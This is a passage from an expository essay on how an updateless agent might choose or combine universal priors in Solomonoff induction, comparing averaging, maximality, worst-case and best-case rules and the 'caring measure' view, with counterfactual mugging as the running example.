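These methods can give different answers in the two-program version of counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent is considering two machines, R and T. On R, the programs for worlds A and B both have 110 bits. On T, A's program still has 110 bits but B's has only 100, so B has 1,024 times A's weight. Omega gives a prize of $10,000 in A and asks for $100 in B. Relative to refusing, and in units of 2^(−110) dollars, paying is worth 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 on R and 10,000 − 1,024 · 100 = −92,400 on T. An agent that used only R would therefore pay, and one that used only T would refuse.

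### Averaging the machines

A single machine can average R and T. It reads one bit, then runs R on the rest of its input if the bit is 0 and T if the bit is 1. Every world gets half its weight on R plus half its weight on T. Paying is worth (9,900 − 92,400)/2 = −41,250 on this machine, so the agent refuses. The agent would pay if it gave R more than about 90% of the weight.

Giving every machine equal weight isn't neutral, because the result depends on how each machine encodes its programs. Suppose we replace T with a machine that runs T's programs only after twenty 0s and prints nothing on any other input. This divides all of T's weights by about a million, so the new machine ranks policies exactly as T does. But in the average, the loss from paying on T falls from 92,400 to less than 0.1, and the agent pays. Rescaling each machine's weights to sum to one doesn't solve the problem in general,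 because the new machine could use its spare inputs to compute a world where the agent's choice makes no difference.

Young considers averaging over all universal machines. His method, hierarchical Solomonoff induction, gives each machine a positive weight and predicts with the weighted sum of their priors. He calls these weights a hyperprior. No program can decide in general whether a machine is universal, so nobody can list exactly the universal ones. But the method can use a list that includes other machines, as long as it doesn't omit any universal one.

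Young proved that these averages are exactly the universal mixtures. Wood and colleagues had already shown that the universal mixtures are exactly the priors of universal machines, so the averages form the same set of priors as the single machines do.

The first half of the proof shows that any average is a universal mixture. Some universal mixture ξ on the list has a positive weight v in the average. Since ξ is a weighted sum of all lower-semicomputable semimeasures, we can substitute that sum for ξ. Every semimeasure then has a positive weight in the average, at least v times its weight in ξ, so the average is a universal mixture.

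For the second half, start with any universal mixture ξ and any average c. Since c is a lower-semicomputable semimeasure, it is one of the components of ξ. Choose a positive number δ smaller than its weight there, and separate that much of c from the rest:

ξ = δ · c + (1 − δ) · ξ′.

The remainder, ξ′, still gives every semimeasure a positive weight, so it is a universal mixture and is on the list. The right-hand side is therefore an average over the list that gives ξ′ a weight of at least 1 − δ, and c supplies positive weights for everything else.

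So averaging over all machines doesn't exclude any prior, not even U_bad's, and averaging again over different hyperpriors produces the same class. Young concludes that if some smaller class of universal machines is better suited to induction, we can't get it by weighting machines arbitrarily. Particular weights need a justification. Infinitely many machines can't have equal weights. Müller's random walk was meant to supply natural weights, but it has no stationary distribution over all universal machines. We could weight each machine by the length of the prefix that R needs to imitate it, but this makes R the reference machine again. R's own prior already contains such an average, since R can imitate every other machine.

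Young's method can recover from a poor hyperprior by learning. He designed it for a dataset of separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. After each sequence, the method multiplies every machine's weight by the probability the machine gave that sequence. If R gives each of ten sequences eight times the probability that T does, the ratio of R's weight to T's grows by a factor of 2^30. Over the whole dataset, the method loses at most log₂(1/h) bits more than a predictor that knows the true source, where h is the source's weight in the hyperprior. The average extra loss per sequence therefore shrinks to zero as the number of sequences grows.

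Young says that his method depends on the hyperprior as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. An updateless agent could use his averages but not his way of correcting them. If it let the documents it had read in world B shift weight from T to R, it would change the ratio of A to B in response to its observations.

### Acting only where the machines agree

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that an agent may have no good reason to settle on one probability distribution. It can instead keep a set of distributions, called a representor, and follow the maximality rule, under which it prefers one option to another only if that option's expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. An appendix, written mostly by Jesse Clifton, applies this idea to Solomonoff's prior. Many programming languages seem natural, so Clifton thinks a set of priors is more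 reasonable than a single prior or mixture picked "from a hat".

Under this rule, an agent whose set contains R and T prefers neither paying nor refusing. This differs from indifference, where an extra dollar on the prize would be enough to make the agent pay. Here, even a prize of $11,000 leaves the agent with no preference, because it still isn't large enough on T. DiGiovanni calls this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The agent prefers paying only when the prize exceeds $102,400, and refusing only when it is below $100.

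Adding a machine to the set can remove preferences but never create them. If the set contains every universal machine, the rule permits every policy, for much the same reason that every policy is Pareto optimal in Leike and Hutter's result. The agent therefore has to leave some machines out if it is to prefer one policy to another.

An agent could accept only machines whose compiler constants relative to R are at most c bits in each direction. If paying is better on R, it is guaranteed to be better on all of these machines when the weighted gain on R exceeds the weighted loss by a factor of more than 2^(2c), which is about a million for c = 10. Since A and B have equal weight on R, a prize of more than about $105 million would guarantee that paying Omega $100 is better on every accepted machine when c = 10. Nesov's original prize is enough only if c is at most 3.

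A small c also leaves few machines in the set. A limit of ten bits would probably admit little more than slight variants of R. A limit of 1,000 bits might admit several independently designed minimal languages, but guaranteeing agreement would then require a factor of about 10^602. The machines may agree at much lower stakes, but we would have to compare their programs to find out. The agent still has to choose c and R.

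An agent that uses a hand-picked list of machines can avoid worst-case bounds, because it only needs the weights on those machines. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, suggest selecting finitely many machines that seem natural, and mention ones based on C, Haskell and lambda calculus as candidates. They think this makes the problem less serious but doesn't fully resolve it. Someone still has to decide whether LISP belongs on the list, and adding a single machine can leave the agent undecided where it had a clear preference before.

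When the rule permits more than one option, DiGiovanni suggests choosing for other reasons, such as moral duties that don't depend on total consequences. This is little help to an updateless agent whose utility function already includes everything it cares about. The agent would have to choose arbitrarily or follow a default, such as refusing, and someone would have to specify the default.

An updateless agent avoids one danger of indecision. Suppose Omega makes a second offer, under which the agent gives up $11,000 in A and gets $90 in B. Accepting this offer alone is bad on R and good on T, so the maximality rule permits either answer, as with the first offer. But an agent that accepts both offers loses $1,000 in A and $10 in B, which is worse on every machine than refusing both. An agent that considers each offer separately could make this mistake. An updateless agent compares whole policies,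 so the rule excludes accepting both.

Maximality can also permit an option that isn't best on any machine. Suppose Omega would accept $60 for a prize of $3,000. This smaller deal is worth 2,940 on R and −58,440 on T. Maximality permits it because it beats refusing on R and the full payment on T, even though the full payment is better on R and refusing is better on T. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast maximality with a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability distribution in the set. E-admissibility excludes the smaller deal even if we add every weighted average of R and T to the set. The smaller deal is better than refusing only when R has more than about 95% of the weight, and the full payment is then better still. E-admissibility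 still permits both paying in full and refusing, so the agent has to choose between them.

One objection to sets of priors is that choosing the set is as arbitrary as choosing a single prior. DiGiovanni grants that the set's boundaries are somewhat arbitrary but replies that this is no reason to make all our other choices arbitrarily. A second objection is that an agent has to act, so it should act on its best guess. DiGiovanni answers that an agent forced to name a best guess need not believe it. Sterkenburg describes a more traditional defence of a single prior, which he calls the Bayesian establishment view. On this view, a prior expresses the assumptions someone brings to an inference, and nobody can justify these assumptions absolutely.

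I think the first objection is serious, because the agreement method needs either c and R or a list of machines. But the method still usefully separates verdicts that hold throughout the set from those that depend on which member we choose. A single prior gives an answer in both cases without distinguishing them.

### Judging by the worst case

The worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, ranks each policy by its lowest expected value on any machine in the set. In the two-machine example, the lowest value is −92,400 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. The rule gives a definite answer except in a tie, but a single machine can make the agent very cautious. If we add a machine on which A takes 30 bits more than B, the agent refuses to pay $100 for any prize below about $107 billion.

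The example so far counts only gains and losses relative to refusing, but the worst-case rule compares total values. Suppose the worlds that Omega's offer doesn't affect are worth 100,000 units more on T than on R. If we set the value of refusing on R to 0, then refusing on T is worth 100,000, and paying is worth 9,900 on R and 7,600 on T. The worst case is now 7,600 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays. An agent with a single prior could ignore the unaffected worlds, but under the worst-case rule they help determine which machine gives the worst case.

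The agent could instead minimise its greatest regret, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best policy on the same machine. The value of the unaffected worlds then cancels out. Paying has a regret of 92,400 on T, while refusing has a regret of 9,900 on R, so the agent refuses. But if we again replace T with the machine that needs twenty extra 0s, the regret of paying falls below 0.1 and the agent pays. Maximality isn't sensitive to this change or to the value of unaffected worlds, because it compares policies on each machine separately.

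Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism combines worst-case reasoning with a prior. Each hypothesis can be a set of distributions. For example, a hypothesis might specify that a fair coin produces the even-numbered bits of a sequence but leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. The agent finds a policy's worst-case value under each hypothesis, then averages these values using its prior. If the agent's actions make no difference under a hypothesis, that hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's average, so the agent can ignore it.

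To use this approach for machine choice, we have to decide whether R and T belong to the same hypothesis. If they do, the agent uses the worst-case rule. If they are separate hypotheses, it averages over them and needs weights for the machines. The agent also needs a prior over hypotheses, and favouring simple ones requires a way to measure simplicity.

An agent that updates on an observation can misidentify the worst case if it ignores the branches that didn't happen. Suppose one distribution gives an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gives it a probability of 0.01. Under both, the agent's plan earns 0.8 if the observation occurs and 1 otherwise. The plan's total value is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.9 under the first distribution and 0.01 · 0.8 + 0.99 · 1 = 0.998 under the second, so the first is the worst case. An agent that kept only the observed branch's contribution would compare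 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4 with 0.01 · 0.8 = 0.008 and treat the second as the worst case. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this error by recording the value that each distribution assigns to the branches that didn't happen. An updateless agent doesn't need this record because it always evaluates its whole policy.

Kosoy uses the worst case because it can provide guarantees. For suitable classes of hypotheses, if the real environment satisfies a hypothesis, an agent that learns for long enough and cares enough about the future gets at least the value guaranteed under that hypothesis. It is harder to say what the worst-case rule would guarantee for a set of machines. R and T can contain exactly the same worlds and differ only in how they weight them, so the real environment doesn't make one of the machines correct.

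Imprecision can also arise within a single machine's prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats the probability that a semimeasure leaves unassigned as total ignorance. This turns the prior into a set of distributions, but the set still depends on the choice of machine.

### Judging by the best case

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic AIXI*, take the opposite approach. They write that using several priors "decreases the arbitrariness of picking the prior or reference machine". At each step, their agent finds the policy with the highest value under any single prior in its set, takes that policy's next action, and then recalculates.

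Optimism helps an agent that has to act to learn. Suppose the agent's set of priors contains an ordinary one and a dogmatic one that assigns high probability to hell if the agent leaves policy π. If leaving π has a higher expected value under the ordinary prior than staying has under either prior, the optimistic agent leaves and can find out whether leaving actually leads to hell.

Sunehag and Hutter later proved that such an agent eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best value still available to it, under two conditions. Every prior in its finite set must give the true environment positive weight, and from some point on, the best value expected under at least one prior must be at least as high as the best value achievable in the true environment. As with other guarantees of this kind, the best value still available may be low because the agent has already fallen into a trap.

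Optimism can lower an agent's average return even without traps. In one of Sunehag and Hutter's examples, one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8, and another returns between 0.2 and 0.85. The optimist picks the second because its best case is better. If every return within each range is equally likely, the second option returns 0.525 on average and the first 0.75.

An updateless optimist would lose the main advantage of this approach. It would choose its whole policy at the start and never recalculate, so a disappointing result couldn't make it switch to another prior. It would pick the policy with the highest value on any machine. That policy is optimal for the machine on which it reaches that value, so the agent would follow that one machine's weights forever.

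## Could the weights express what an agent cares about?

Averaging the machines, waiting for them to agree and guarding against the worst case are all ways of coping with the risk of choosing the wrong machine. That risk exists if the weights are beliefs, because beliefs can be mistaken. But if the weights measure how much an agent cares about each world, the choice of machine may need no more defence than any other preference.

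### Dai's four readings

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) sets out four possible meanings of the weights. The mainstream view is that only one possible world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one. Choosing a machine is then a guess made before seeing any evidence, and a forecaster whose machine needs a long program for the real world may make many more errors. Dai's objection is that we have no basis for a good guess, because we know nothing about the process that made one world real and not another. Most possible worlds are also lifeless, so on this view we are very lucky to exist.

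The luck disappears if all possible worlds are real and the weights express an agent's uncertainty about which one it is in. Choosing a machine is still a guess, but now it is a guess about which world the agent is in. Before the agent has observed anything, it has no reason to favour one world over another, yet it can't give infinitely many worlds equal weights.

A third possibility is that some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. People who hold this view sometimes call the quantity "reality fluid". A machine would then be right or wrong depending on whether it gave the correct weights. But an agent might never discover that it was using the wrong machine, since the inhabitants of a world would notice no difference if their world were half as real.

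Dai's last reading is that all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. This makes sense because decision theory multiplies probabilities by utilities anyway. The choice of machine becomes a preference, which Dai admits still seems arbitrary, but agents are allowed to have arbitrary values. He also describes this reading less favorably, as adding another hard problem to the category of "values", where it may never be solved.

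Dai leans towards the caring reading because arbitrariness is a problem for all four readings, but least for this one. A prior should represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information. A universal prior, for example, reveals which universal machine it uses, and Dai asks where that information came from. Appealing to our genes doesn't answer the question if we trust our inborn expectations because evolution worked like Bayesian updating. Those expectations would then be evolution's posterior, which depends on an earlier prior.

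The caring reading also suits an updateless agent. In the two-program version of counterfactual mugging, an agent that hears Omega's request knows that it is in world B. An updated belief about which world is real, or about which one the agent is in if both are real, would give A a weight of zero, but the updateless agent still uses w(A). On the caring reading, this needs no special explanation, because world A exists, the agent cares what happens there, and paying $100 in B yields $10,000 in A. Learning that it is in B needn't change how much the agent cares about A.

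### Why should greater measure matter?

Dai (2001) had raised the underlying question eight years earlier in *relevance of the real measure*, which imagines that only two universes are possible, X with measure 0.9 and Y with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment has one result in X and another in Y. Before the experiment, someone offers you a $10 bet at even odds on the result that occurs in X. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth 0.9 · $10 − 0.1 · $10 = $8, so the usual answer is to take it.

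This calculation assumes that you care about each universe in proportion to its measure. Someone who cares only about Y should decline, because accepting would lose them $10 there. Dai thought that declining could be rational even if X had measure 1 and Y had measure 0, because Y would still exist in some Platonic sense and one could still care about it.

Finney replied that in the theory they were discussing, measure determines how likely a person is to have one experience rather than another, so it isn't just a number attached to a universe. Without that link, the theory would explain nothing. Someone in a single universe could also choose to care only about an outcome with a 10% chance and bet on it. Finney granted that this would be rational in a certain sense, but said it would have bad consequences in practice.

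Dai answered that utility should depend on what happens in the world, not on what one experiences. Otherwise everyone would want to keep re-running simulations of their favourite experiences. People already care about effects they will never see; for example, they write wills and set up foundations.

Finney then imagined two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labelling one 0.9 and the other 0.1 would change nothing for the people inside. Running the first simulation nine times as often might make its inhabitants more likely to experience that world, although Finney didn't find this explanation of measure helpful. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and saw no obvious reason for them to care nine times as much about a world because it was run nine times as often.

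He proposed dropping the objective measure. In his view, all possible universes exist, and the measure is part of an agent's utility function, where it represents how much the agent cares about each universe. The theory then determines how an agent should act given the measure it has adopted. For example, someone who adopts the speed prior should act as if large-scale quantum computation were impossible.

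Finney's argument has some force for a person who wants to have good experiences, but less for an updateless agent, which is willing to accept losses for the sake of benefits in worlds it knows it isn't in.

### Only the product affects choices

An agent's choices can't show whether its weights are beliefs or concerns. Suppose two people are offered Dai's bet, and each values a dollar in X the same as a dollar in Y. The first gives X and Y weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the bet is worth 9 − 1 = 8 to her and she accepts. The second has the opposite weights, so the bet is worth 1 − 9 = −8 to him and he declines.

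The third person has the same weights as the first, but thinks that a dollar in Y matters 81 times as much as a dollar in X. For her, the bet is worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 81 · 10 = −72. This is nine times its value for the second person, and the same is true of any other bet on X and Y. So the second and third people will always choose alike, even though the second gives Y a high weight and the third gives it a low weight but cares much more about what happens there.

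An updateless agent maximises V(π), a weighted sum of utilities across worlds. If we multiply the weight of world p by a positive number k(p) and divide all its utilities by k(p), V(π) stays the same for every policy π. An agent that uses machine T therefore behaves exactly like one that uses R and multiplies the utilities in each world p by w_T(p)/w_R(p).

For instance, suppose A and B have equal weight on R, but B has 1,024 times A's weight on T. An agent that refuses to pay Omega might be using T, or it might be using R and think that a dollar in B matters 1,024 times as much as a dollar in A. Omega couldn't tell which from the agent's choices.

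To separate the weights from the utilities, we need a rule for comparing outcomes in different worlds, such as counting a happy life equally wherever it occurs. Given such a rule, we can infer the agent's weights from its choices. But the rule is a claim about value, and someone who thinks lives in simple worlds matter more will reject it.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compared Dai's proposal to Nesov's essay *Representing Preference by Probability Measures*. Nesov draws on a decision theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent ranks propositions, including ones about its own actions. Each proposition E has a probability P(E) and a utility, which is the average utility of the worlds where E is true. If Q(E) is the probability times the utility, the agent prefers the proposition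 with the higher Q(E)/P(E).

We can draw each proposition as an arrow that goes P(E) to the right and Q(E) up, or down if Q(E) is negative. The agent prefers arrows with a greater slope. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle and they still point to the right, their order by slope stays the same. But their probabilities change, because the rotation changes how far each arrow goes to the right.

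Suppose worlds A and B each have probability 0.5, and utilities of 0.6 and −0.6. Their arrows are (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3). We rotate both by 45 degrees anticlockwise and stretch them so that the probabilities still add up to one. This turns each arrow (P, Q) into (P − Q, P + Q).

| Proposition | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 |
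| B | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still ranks A first, "A or B" second and B last, but A's probability has fallen from 50% to 20%. In general, this rotation turns a utility of u into (1 + u)/(1 − u), which rises with u for u below 1, so the ranking of propositions stays the same for any number of worlds.

The rotation shows that a ranking of propositions may not determine a unique set of probabilities, but a rotation is much less flexible than the change from w(p) to k(p) · w(p). It preserves the probability ratio between two worlds with the same utility, so it can't in general turn R's weights into T's. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, no rotation is possible, because some arrow would always end up pointing left.

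The two results differ because Jeffrey's agent has preferences about which world is actual. It can prefer that A be true rather than B, which helps fix how utilities in A compare with utilities in B. An updateless agent ranks only policies and cannot choose which programs exist, so its choices do not determine that comparison.

### Caring about simple worlds

Scott Garrabrant's *Preferences without Existence* (2014) treats the weights as how much an agent cares about each world. Garrabrant believes in a multiverse of mathematical structures but denies that some parts exist more or are more likely than others. He cares more about simple worlds, so he makes the same choices as someone who thinks simple worlds are more probable.

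*I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014) illustrates this with purple pumpkins. In a multiverse of all mathematically possible worlds, one version of you is about to see purple pumpkins fall from the sky. You don't prepare for this because a world where it happens needs a longer program than one where it doesn't, so you care about it less. If the pumpkins add 100 bits, that world matters to you only 2^(−100) times as much. A person with a different reference machine might spend a fortune on a pumpkin shelter. Garrabrant could call that person's preference odd, but couldn't say it rests on a false prediction.

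One consequence that Benya finds unsettling is that we can't be sure we live in a simple world, even if we find simple laws of physics. Suppose someone had intervened in Earth's history so that orchids never evolved, without changing the laws of physics. The inhabitants would discover the same simple laws as we have and conclude that a program for those laws would produce their world, when it would actually produce one with orchids. On Garrabrant's view, we should still act as if we live in a simple world, because that is the best policy for the people who really do, and the outcome matters most there.

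### Is caring any less arbitrary than believing?

Caring more about worlds with short programs on one particular machine seems as arbitrary as believing those worlds are more likely. Garrabrant replies, in the comments on Benya's essay, that these weights are the closest he can get to treating all worlds equally. Suppose every infinite string of bits is the input for a world, and the machine may read only the beginning of the string. If each string deserves the same care, every program gets its usual weight of 2^(−length).

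But what counts as equal treatment depends on the machine. An agent that cares equally about all inputs to U_bad gives half of its concern to the machine's built-in string s, while an agent that cares equally about all inputs to U_nice gives s almost none.

Garrabrant also considers the objection that many of these inputs produce identical worlds. A million copies of one good thing may seem less valuable than a million different good things, in which case we shouldn't count every input separately. He suspects this intuition is right within a single universe but wrong for universes that never interact.

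In another comment on the same essay, Dai is more cautious about universal weights. As he sees it, the original argument for the universal prior was that it is close enough to the right prior, whatever that is, for evidence to remove the difference. He suggests a similar argument about caring. A human brain contains a finite amount of information, so a person's concern for different worlds can't be too far from some universal prior. An agent with universal weights would therefore look fairly reasonable to us, even though it had the wrong values.

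How close a universal prior comes to a person's weights depends on how much information the person's values contain. If an n-bit program can compute the weights, the prior gives every world at least about 2^(−n) times the weight that the person does. This guarantee is extremely weak for values that take a million bits to describe, and an updateless agent can't rely on evidence to make up the difference. Dai warns against treating the universal prior as a standard for what we should care about. He thinks it may be a distraction, and that we first need to understand what it means for people to have particular values when they don't have built-in utility functions.

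A quantum version of this idea avoids some of the arbitrariness. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch. Hilary Greaves argued in 2004 that a person who knows this can treat the branch weights, which are squared amplitudes, as a "caring measure" of how much to care about her successors in each branch. These weights come from physics, and David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that rational agents must use them. A simplified version of the argument starts with two branches of weight 1/3 and 2/3. If the larger branch splits into two of weight 1/3 and the agent doesn't mind the split, she should care about all three equally, and so twice as much about the original larger branch as about the smaller one. Critics dispute the argument's assumptions about rationality. Programs can split too, since a program that ignores its next input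 bit is equivalent to two programs that are one bit longer. But the number of equal parts each world gets depends on the reference machine, and no law of physics determines which machine to use.

### The objection from evolution

People don't seem to have chosen to care about ordinary outcomes more than strange ones. Animals that prepared for the wrong events left fewer descendants, and this seems to require that some events really were more probable, whatever the animals cared about.

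Dai accepted this argument for a single universe, where a person who bets only on unlikely outcomes won't survive long, so evolution eliminates such preferences. In a multiverse, though, this person would do very well in the universes they care about, while people with ordinary preferences would do badly there, so Dai saw a symmetry between the two kinds of people. Finney agreed that there was some symmetry, but thought that measure breaks it, because each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds. This assumes that measure determines what we should expect to experience, the link Dai thought irrelevant to what we should care about.

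In a comment on Benya's essay, Nesov says he thinks evolution probably gave minds a preference for simple explanations by killing off the ones that expected things to happen because they had never happened before. He acknowledges that he relies on the same preference when he chooses this explanation over magic in a weird world. Evolution may explain why we expect the world to be orderly, but it doesn't give us an independent reason to expect this.

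Even if evolution responded to an objective measure, it wouldn't give an updateless agent a complete set of weights. Natural selection could only favour organisms that did well in the world where they lived. How much our ancestors cared about a world that their observations ruled out didn't affect their survival, unless something in their own world responded to that concern. But whether an updateless agent should pay Omega depends on how much it cares about such a world, through the ratio w(A)/w(B).

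### Can anyone be wrong about the weights?

If there is no fact about which worlds are real, one could apparently choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why anyone would adopt a simplicity prior, under which horrible things can happen to them, instead of this "wishful thinking" prior. Dai replied that people also care about worlds where things go badly and want to make decisions that improve those worlds. He compared adopting the wishful thinking prior to changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite utility.

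Dai also suggested asking whether you would start putting all your money into lottery tickets if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you would carry on much as before, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds. Dai thinks that ordinary wishful thinking is a mistake about what one's prior implies. The brain gets a reward for expecting good things, even if faulty reasoning produced the expectation. So even if the weights express what people care about, people can still miscalculate what their own weights recommend.

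Daniel Kokotajlo, in the comments on Benya's essay, objects that one could use this method to defend almost any theory. Suppose you believe that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter, and that everything physically possible happens somewhere in a very large universe. You could defend the first belief by saying that you care most about the copies of yourself who have such a teapot in their solar system. Garrabrant admits that there is no objective difference between this move and his own. He compares it to ethics, where he thinks that killing really is bad, and not just because he thinks so.

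Kokotajlo also suspects that people like Garrabrant don't really value simplicity, but wish they did because it would save their theory. He would bet that if someone proved that an objective measure favoured simple worlds, Garrabrant would go back to valuing every world equally. Garrabrant agrees that an objective measure would replace his subjective one. He says each world has only one weight, so he would not count simplicity twice.

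In Kokotajlo's last example, people disagree about which simplicity prior to use, and the priors make different predictions about an experiment at a large particle collider. If the weights are preferences, this is an ethical disagreement that no experiment can resolve. After the experiment, the side that seems to have lost can say that it never made a prediction and has only learned that it is in a more complicated world.

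This is a problem for anyone who wants experiments to show that a prior was wrong. It matters less for everyday decisions, because in ordinary problems the two sides would still come to act alike as the results accumulated, though they could disagree permanently about counterfactual mugging.

Benya writes that an agent can also be mistaken about what it cares about. Benya considers a plan to act as if existence were a real distinction, and to switch to Garrabrant's approach only after an event such as a bell ringing and a voice telling everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse with no measure. If describing the voice takes 300 extra bits, an agent that cares about worlds according to their program length gives a world with the voice 2^(−300) times the weight of the same world without it. Being right in worlds with the voice would gain the agent almost nothing, so the plan would be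 silly.

But the plan seems rather good to Benya. He concludes that he cares less about a world with one disorderly event than about a fully simple one, but that the difference is much smaller than program lengths imply. He also isn't sure that there is no real measure, and thinks it would matter a great deal if there were one.

On the caring reading, an agent might therefore work out its concerns first and then look for a machine that fits them. Wood and colleagues showed that any weights that meet the conditions for a universal mixture come from some machine. For example, a machine with a short codeword for "one strange event" would fit Benya's concerns better than an ordinary machine does. But introspection is unlikely to be accurate to within a few bits, and few people have a settled view on whether one world they will never see matters 64 or 128 times as much as another.

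### Bets instead of a prior

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, asks which universal machine to use but doesn't choose one. His example is a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. On some convoluted machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. Defenders of Solomonoff's method can reply that the probabilities from different machines converge given unlimited evidence, but Matolcsi has limited evidence and wants to know whether to go next door. He believes every formal prior he can think of has this problem, so he gives up on using one to define probabilities.

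One commenter on Matolcsi's essay strongly suspects that any natural machine, even one that could solve the halting problem, would give nearly the same probabilities once they were updated on our observations. This might reassure Matolcsi about Bigfoot, but an updateless agent uses the probabilities from before the update.

Matolcsi next tries to define probabilities by betting odds, but finds that weight and utility can't be separated. Suppose you can have either $1 if there is no hyperinflation or $10 if there is. If you think hyperinflation has a probability of 1/2 but would make a dollar worth a hundredth as much, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second only 0.05. Someone who inferred your beliefs from your choice, without allowing for the fall in money's value, would think you considered hyperinflation very unlikely.

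Chocolate keeps its value better, but using it to measure probabilities is a problem in the Sleeping Beauty case. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. At each waking, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p. If she values two forgotten chocolates twice as much as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If she values two identical, forgotten chocolates no more than one, she is indifferent when p is about 0.382. The probability of heads implied by her choices therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

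Matolcsi's best candidate is a bet in which the stake is whether a new happy planet appears far away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. This provides a common scale, because the planet should be equally valuable whether or not there is hyperinflation. The scale fails for more abstract questions, such as whether you are in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. The bet also can't settle whether the weights in V(π) are beliefs or concerns, because an agent's preference between a happy planet in A and one in B reveals only the product of weight and utility.

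He concludes that probabilities are useful for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain. For stranger questions, he wants to know which action leads to a better world by his values, and he admits that this requires some way to weigh consequences across infinitely many possible worlds. Some commenters on the essay think these weights are simply a "caring measure". Another commenter objects that he expects the sun to rise because he finds the norms behind inductive reasoning intuitive, not because he cares more about worlds where it does. He adds that norms of belief can differ from preferences even if neither is objective.

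Matolcsi continues the argument in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He says he doesn't believe in objective morality but thinks some ways of making moral decisions are better than others by his own values. He no longer assumes that the weights should come from mathematics. In the essay's discussion of God, he writes that his religious friends could rightly object that he had no good reason to privilege mathematical weightings, so he starts from a broader range of weightings that someone might care about.
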